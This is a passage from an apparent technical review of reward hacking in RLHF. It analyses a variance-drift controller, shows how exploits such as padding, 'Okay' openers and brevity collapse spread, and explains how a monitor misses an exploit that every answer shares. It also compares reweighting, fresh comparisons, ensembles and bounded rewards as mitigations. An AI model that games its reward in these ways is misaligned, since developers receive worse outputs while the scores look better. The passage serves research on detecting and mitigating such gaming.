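Even with a threshold of 0.40, the controller gained 2.8 points. If the shares start equal and one grows at the expense of the other two, a drift of 0.11 means the largest share has reached about 56%, while a drift of 0.40 means it has reached about 77%. The largest share would have had to reach that higher level at some point in a run that ended with only modest drift. This is possible, especially if the shares fluctuate from batch to batch, but the paper's graph of drift over time is only a sketch. A record of the measured drift and of every step at which the controller acted would show whether it happened.

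Chance plausibly explains part of this. The paper reports a single figure for each setting, with no spread across random seeds. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, an ordinary win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps at the fifth epoch, which are much larger and appear with both preference models. By then the drift in the uncontrolled run with the larger model had also reached 0.27, so the controller would have had drift to correct.

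Even where the controller clearly acted, the experiment doesn't show whether the reweighting or the stronger KL penalty helped, because switching the controller off removes both. Since β can rise twentyfold and takes hundreds of steps to come down, the penalty alone might hold the policy near its best point, much as stopping early would. Umer and colleagues could separate the two effects with one run that only reweights the dimensions and another that only changes β.

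With the lowest threshold, τ = 0.05, the policy did slightly worse than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that healthy training also concentrates variance in the dimensions that matter for the prompts, and that correcting this too early discards real progress. Drift alone therefore doesn't distinguish learning from exploitation, so the method relies on the threshold to separate them. Choosing a good threshold requires an outside measure of quality, although the method needs none while it runs. The default threshold was also the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, the test behind the headline result.

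Win rates also rose with group size, from 47.83% with two answers per prompt to 53.62% with four, 56.51% with eight and 56.74% with sixteen. Umer and colleagues attribute the weaker results of small groups to noisy variance estimates, which cause the controller to make poor adjustments. Small groups also weaken the advantages, because with only two answers, normalisation erases the size of the difference between them. The test can't separate this effect from that of the controller's poor adjustments.

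### An exploit that every answer shares

The monitor relies on differences among the answers to a prompt, but a successful exploit can spread until the answers no longer differ. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained 35-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps against Bradley–Terry reward models. In a counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. They didn't test GPRL, but their runs show how widely a habit can spread under a learned reward.

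Suppose a habit adds 0.5 to an answer's score in one of three dimensions, and each dimension otherwise has a variance of 0.02. If a fraction p of the answers have the habit, the habit adds 0.25 × p(1 − p) to that dimension's variance.

| Answers with the habit | Variance it adds | Share of that dimension | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0225 | 52% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 67% | 0.24 |
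| 99% | 0.0025 | 36% | 0.002 |

In this example, the drift exceeds 0.20 only while roughly 30% to 70% of the answers have the habit. During that time the controller lowers the dimension's weight at every step, which might stop the habit from spreading. But if the habit becomes nearly universal, the drift returns almost to zero and the controller relaxes. The rare answers without the habit then score lower than the rest, so training continues to discourage them.

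The monitor should work better for exploits that come in degrees, such as length. Some answers are always longer than others, so length can continue to produce variance after the average has doubled. The monitor would do worse with an exploit that raises the variance of all three dimensions by the same factor, since their shares would not change.

A shift in the shares can also have a harmless cause. If the policy learns to write consistently safe answers, the safety dimension's share of the variance falls. The controller then treats that dimension as neglected and raises its weight, although the remaining differences in safety may be mostly noise.

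Experiments with simpler rewards show how misleading this could be. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. One method they tested, MO-GRPO, weights its rewards equally, as GPRL does before its controller acts. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. With four attempts per problem, it solved 15.1% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for a model trained on correctness alone.

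Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-reward model of GRPO training, that treating the rewards alike leads the policy to the easier one, regardless of which it preferred at the start. In another task, which rewarded negative answers, lowering the weight of the extra reward only delayed the collapse of the smaller model. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct kept the share of solved problems at 45.3% and still shortened the answers by a third.

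They did not test GPRL, and its learned dimensions don't divide clearly into a main goal and an extra one. Worryingly, though, the formula for its controller implies that it would lower the weight on correctness in such a run. Once nearly every answer is short, brevity has almost no variance, while correctness still varies a little, so correctness would account for nearly all of the variance.

Comparing new answers with stored answers from the starting model would avoid this blind spot, because a habit that every new answer shares would still distinguish them from the old ones.

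## Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

GPRL's controller can reduce the influence of its preference model's mistakes, but it can't correct them. A developer can instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes, using either the old comparisons or new ones. Two options that require fewer resources are to combine several reward models and to limit the reward for high scores.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

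A reward model that can't fit every comparison fits the common kinds of answer well and tolerates errors on rare ones. That becomes the wrong compromise once the policy mostly writes answers that used to be rare. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a forerunner of the work on gradient penalties, correct it with importance weights. Each comparison counts more if the current policy is likelier to write that pair of answers than the original policy was:

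$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}\qquad\qquad \text{loss}=-\,w\,\ln\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)$$

Here π is the current policy, π₁ is the policy that generated the compared answers, and y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected answers. On average, the weighted loss on the old data equals the ordinary loss on comparisons between answers from the current policy, so no new labels are needed.

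Suppose the original policy writes 60% short, 35% medium and 5% long summaries, and the current policy writes 10%, 50% and 40%. People prefer a medium summary to a short or long one 80% of the time, and are indifferent between short and long. Of 1,000 comparisons sampled from the original policy, about 515 are between summaries of different lengths.

| Pair | Comparisons | Longer one preferred | Weight | Weighted count |
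|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 420 | 80% | 0.24 | 100 |
| Medium and long | 35 | 20% | 11.4 | 400 |
| Short and long | 60 | 50% | 1.33 | 80 |

A very simple reward model might score summaries only by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each step up in length. Without weights, the best fit adds 0.72 per step, so training pushes the policy towards long summaries. With weights, the best fit subtracts 0.46, which pushes the policy back towards medium ones. But the reweighted model also wrongly scores short summaries above medium ones. The weights make the reward model more accurate where the policy is now but less accurate elsewhere. With enough data, the weights would be unnecessary for a reward model flexible enough to learn that people like medium summaries.

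Ideally the reward model would change after every policy update, but that would take too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 sampled answers. They also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset PPO's value function. Retraining more often worked less well, possibly because the value function needs time to learn each new reward.

An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data and judged the results. The table shows win rates against reference answers after three stages. Each policy had one run, except the smallest policy on summaries, which had three. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

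| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Instructions | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a longer run, a fourth stage raised the gold win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it only to 74.9%. For the smallest policy, retraining the reward model twice increased total training time by 19%.

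### How much the weights contribute

Exact weights quickly become unreliable as the two policies diverge. If the current policy makes every token in a pair of 50-token answers 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such pairs can outweigh the rest of the data. Even in the small example above, 35 comparisons carry 69% of the weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest weight. The bound's sampling-error term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping that term the same takes 100 times as much data.

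They therefore flatten the weights. In the language-model experiments, a first adjustment keeps every weight below 10, and a second raises each weight to the power 0.001, so none exceeds 1.002. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. Most comparisons therefore count almost equally when the reward model is retrained, so it is doubtful that the weights explain the gains.

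Single runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model support the same conclusion. Ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from resetting the reference. The other third could come from the weights or from the retraining itself, since a newly trained reward model may make different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include one. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.3%, with no clear trend.

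Full-strength weights did work in a toy problem where each action was a point in a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. Weights are much easier to control in two dimensions than over a hundred tokens.

The method also requires the probability of every compared answer under the policy that wrote it. A developer can compute this for answers from their own model, but not for answers written by people or by a closed model. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, avoids the problem by using only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every answer.

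At best, importance weighting removes the error that comes from fitting the wrong mix of answers. It can't supply information about answers that appear in no comparison. If the original policy never invented details, the old data may not show that people dislike invented details, however the comparisons are weighted.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the current policy's answers can help correct the reward model. Anthropic collected comparisons in repeated rounds in 2022, partly because its preference model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied what should carry over from one round to the next.

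The experiment had four rounds and used a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
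| Comparisons | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest model, average or lowest score across rounds, or averaged parameters | Small differences at this size |
| Policy | Restart from the original model, continue from the last policy, or interpolate | Restarting was most reliable |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model used. This held even with only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Keeping all the comparisons gave the reward model 4,000 by the end. The main experiments didn't test a single round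 with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so they don't show how much of the advantage of keeping them all came from extra data alone.

An over-optimised policy was hard to recover, even with a better reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because after a long run the policy varies its answers too little to discover better ones. Interpolating between the previous policy's parameters and those it started from led to steady improvement, but didn't recover the runs that had over-optimised most. Restarting avoids the problem, but it discards whatever the policy has learned and requires a full training run in every round.

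Each new reward model also became inaccurate eventually. The distributions of proxy and gold scores became more similar as the policy's answers approached those in the latest comparisons, then diverged again as the answers moved past them. Improvements slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers until the policy starts producing different ones, so each round needs new labels. They don't correct the labellers' own errors, such as a preference for flattery. The experiment could not show this problem because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality. All the trained models were also small.

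### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble needs no new labels. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

$$\text{mean: }\ \bar r\qquad\qquad \text{worst case: }\ \min_i r_i\qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted: }\ \bar r-\lambda s^2$$

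where s² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Take λ = 0.5 and three possible sets of scores.

| Summary | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Padded, four models fooled | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Padded, five models fooled | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

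When only one of the five models scores padding correctly, averaging still favours the padding, but the other two rules favour the accurate summary. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. PPO still over-optimised under these rules, but less than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the rest with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

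Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. The team pretrained five T5 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one was used to pick the best of many answers, models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers much lower than models from the same run did.

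Pretraining largely determines which features of a text a model represents, and fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons leaves much of that unchanged. Reward models that share a pretraining run are therefore likely to extrapolate in similar ways. With the largest of these models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by five that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% when chosen by five pretrained separately.

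Even separately pretrained models shared some errors. In the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the post. When rewarded for factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the members' scores showed no sign of uncertainty.

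Taking the lowest score across several reward models has another weakness. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so one model may give the lowest score only because all its scores are shifted down. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

### Later work on ensembles

Ensembles are still the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both their benefit and their limit. It proves that for n reward models drawn independently from the same training process, the difference in true reward between a policy optimised for their average score and one optimised for the process's expected score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

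Suppose each model's error on an answer is a shared part b plus an independent part with standard deviation s. Averaging five models' scores leaves an error of b plus noise with standard deviation s/√5, or 0.45s. With 20 models the noise falls to 0.22s, but b is unchanged. The proof requires bounded rewards, and its constant can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so it is little help in estimating how many models a long run needs.

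Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that shifts probability towards the lowest of the k scores but pays β for every nat of change. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\!\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

For the padded summary that four models score too highly, this gives 1.78 at β = 10, −0.42 at β = 1 and −1.84 at β = 0.1. It approaches the mean for large β and the worst case for small β. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

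Hahami and colleagues suggest using the strength of the KL penalty as β, so that λ needs no tuning. This could be far too cautious. At β = 0.1, λ would be 5 and the padded summary would score −18, although no model scored it below −2. In best-of-n tests, Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of β don't have to match, so a developer still has to choose how cautious to be. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models.

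Training and running several reward models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, including several scoring layers on one shared network, small add-on modules (LoRA adapters), and a single model with averaged parameters. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages scores within one reward model. It scores each answer under six differently worded instructions and repeats the last step 12 times with random parts of the scoring layer switched off. Using six instructions multiplies the computation by six, and the repetitions add about 7% to the running time. In a small PPO test, gold reward kept rising with this method but peaked and fell with an ordinary reward model. These variants share most or all of a network, so they are unlikely to remove errors that come from pretraining.

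*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes lowering the reward for answers whose representations inside the reward model lie far from those of the starting model's answers. Because this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, it could catch an exploit that every model in an ensemble overrates, but it would also penalise good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

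### Bounding the reward

The last approach keeps the reward model and changes how much its scores count. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares each answer's score with the scores of M reference answers from the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

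Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new answer to a reference answer. With one reference answer, raising the score gap from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Since the reward can't exceed 1, the rare, enormous scores of a heavy-tailed reward model no longer have an outsized effect on the policy.

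The bound doesn't change which answer scores highest. In the earlier summary example, with a plain summary as the reference, PAR changes the rewards for plain, accurate and padded summaries from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. With the original rewards and a KL penalty of β = 0.2, 83% of summaries were padded. If we choose β for the new rewards so that the policy favours accurate over plain summaries as strongly as before, the share falls to 46%. PAR weakens the incentive to pad without removing it, so a long enough run with a weak enough penalty would still lead the policy to produce padded summaries.

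Fu and colleagues tested PAR with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy trained on UltraFeedback. In several PPO runs without PAR, the win rate against the starting model began to fall once the proxy reward passed about 6.0. The threshold was about 0.8 when measured as a predicted preference over the reference answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. Both thresholds would probably differ for another reward model.

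The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the starting model as the baseline and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped reward | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward models with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
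| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR would have prevented a complete collapse for a developer who trained for a whole epoch, but would not have helped one who stopped at the right time. In two-epoch runs, PAR kept its win rate while those of the parameter-averaging and rescaling methods fell. Fu and colleagues nevertheless state that reward hacking is "ultimately unavoidable" if training lasts long enough, and present PAR as a way to lengthen the period in which a developer can safely stop.

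PAR may have helped mainly by stabilising PPO's value function, which learns poorly when rewards are very large. This would explain why the collapsed policy wrote nonsense, and why GRPO, which has no value function, showed no reward hacking in the same setting even without PAR. The mathematical case for the sigmoid is weak. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward, but the bound becomes infinite at the discount factor of 1 used in the experiments. Under another, the sigmoid gives the least noisy updates, but only among rewards whose average already equals the sigmoid.

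PAR adds little computation, because one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, and the starting model can write it before the run. But PAR compresses high rewards, which weakens the signal for real improvement once the policy clearly beats its starting model. GRPO's normalisation can also undo this compression. For example, in a group of two answers with PAR rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, the advantages are still −1 and 1.
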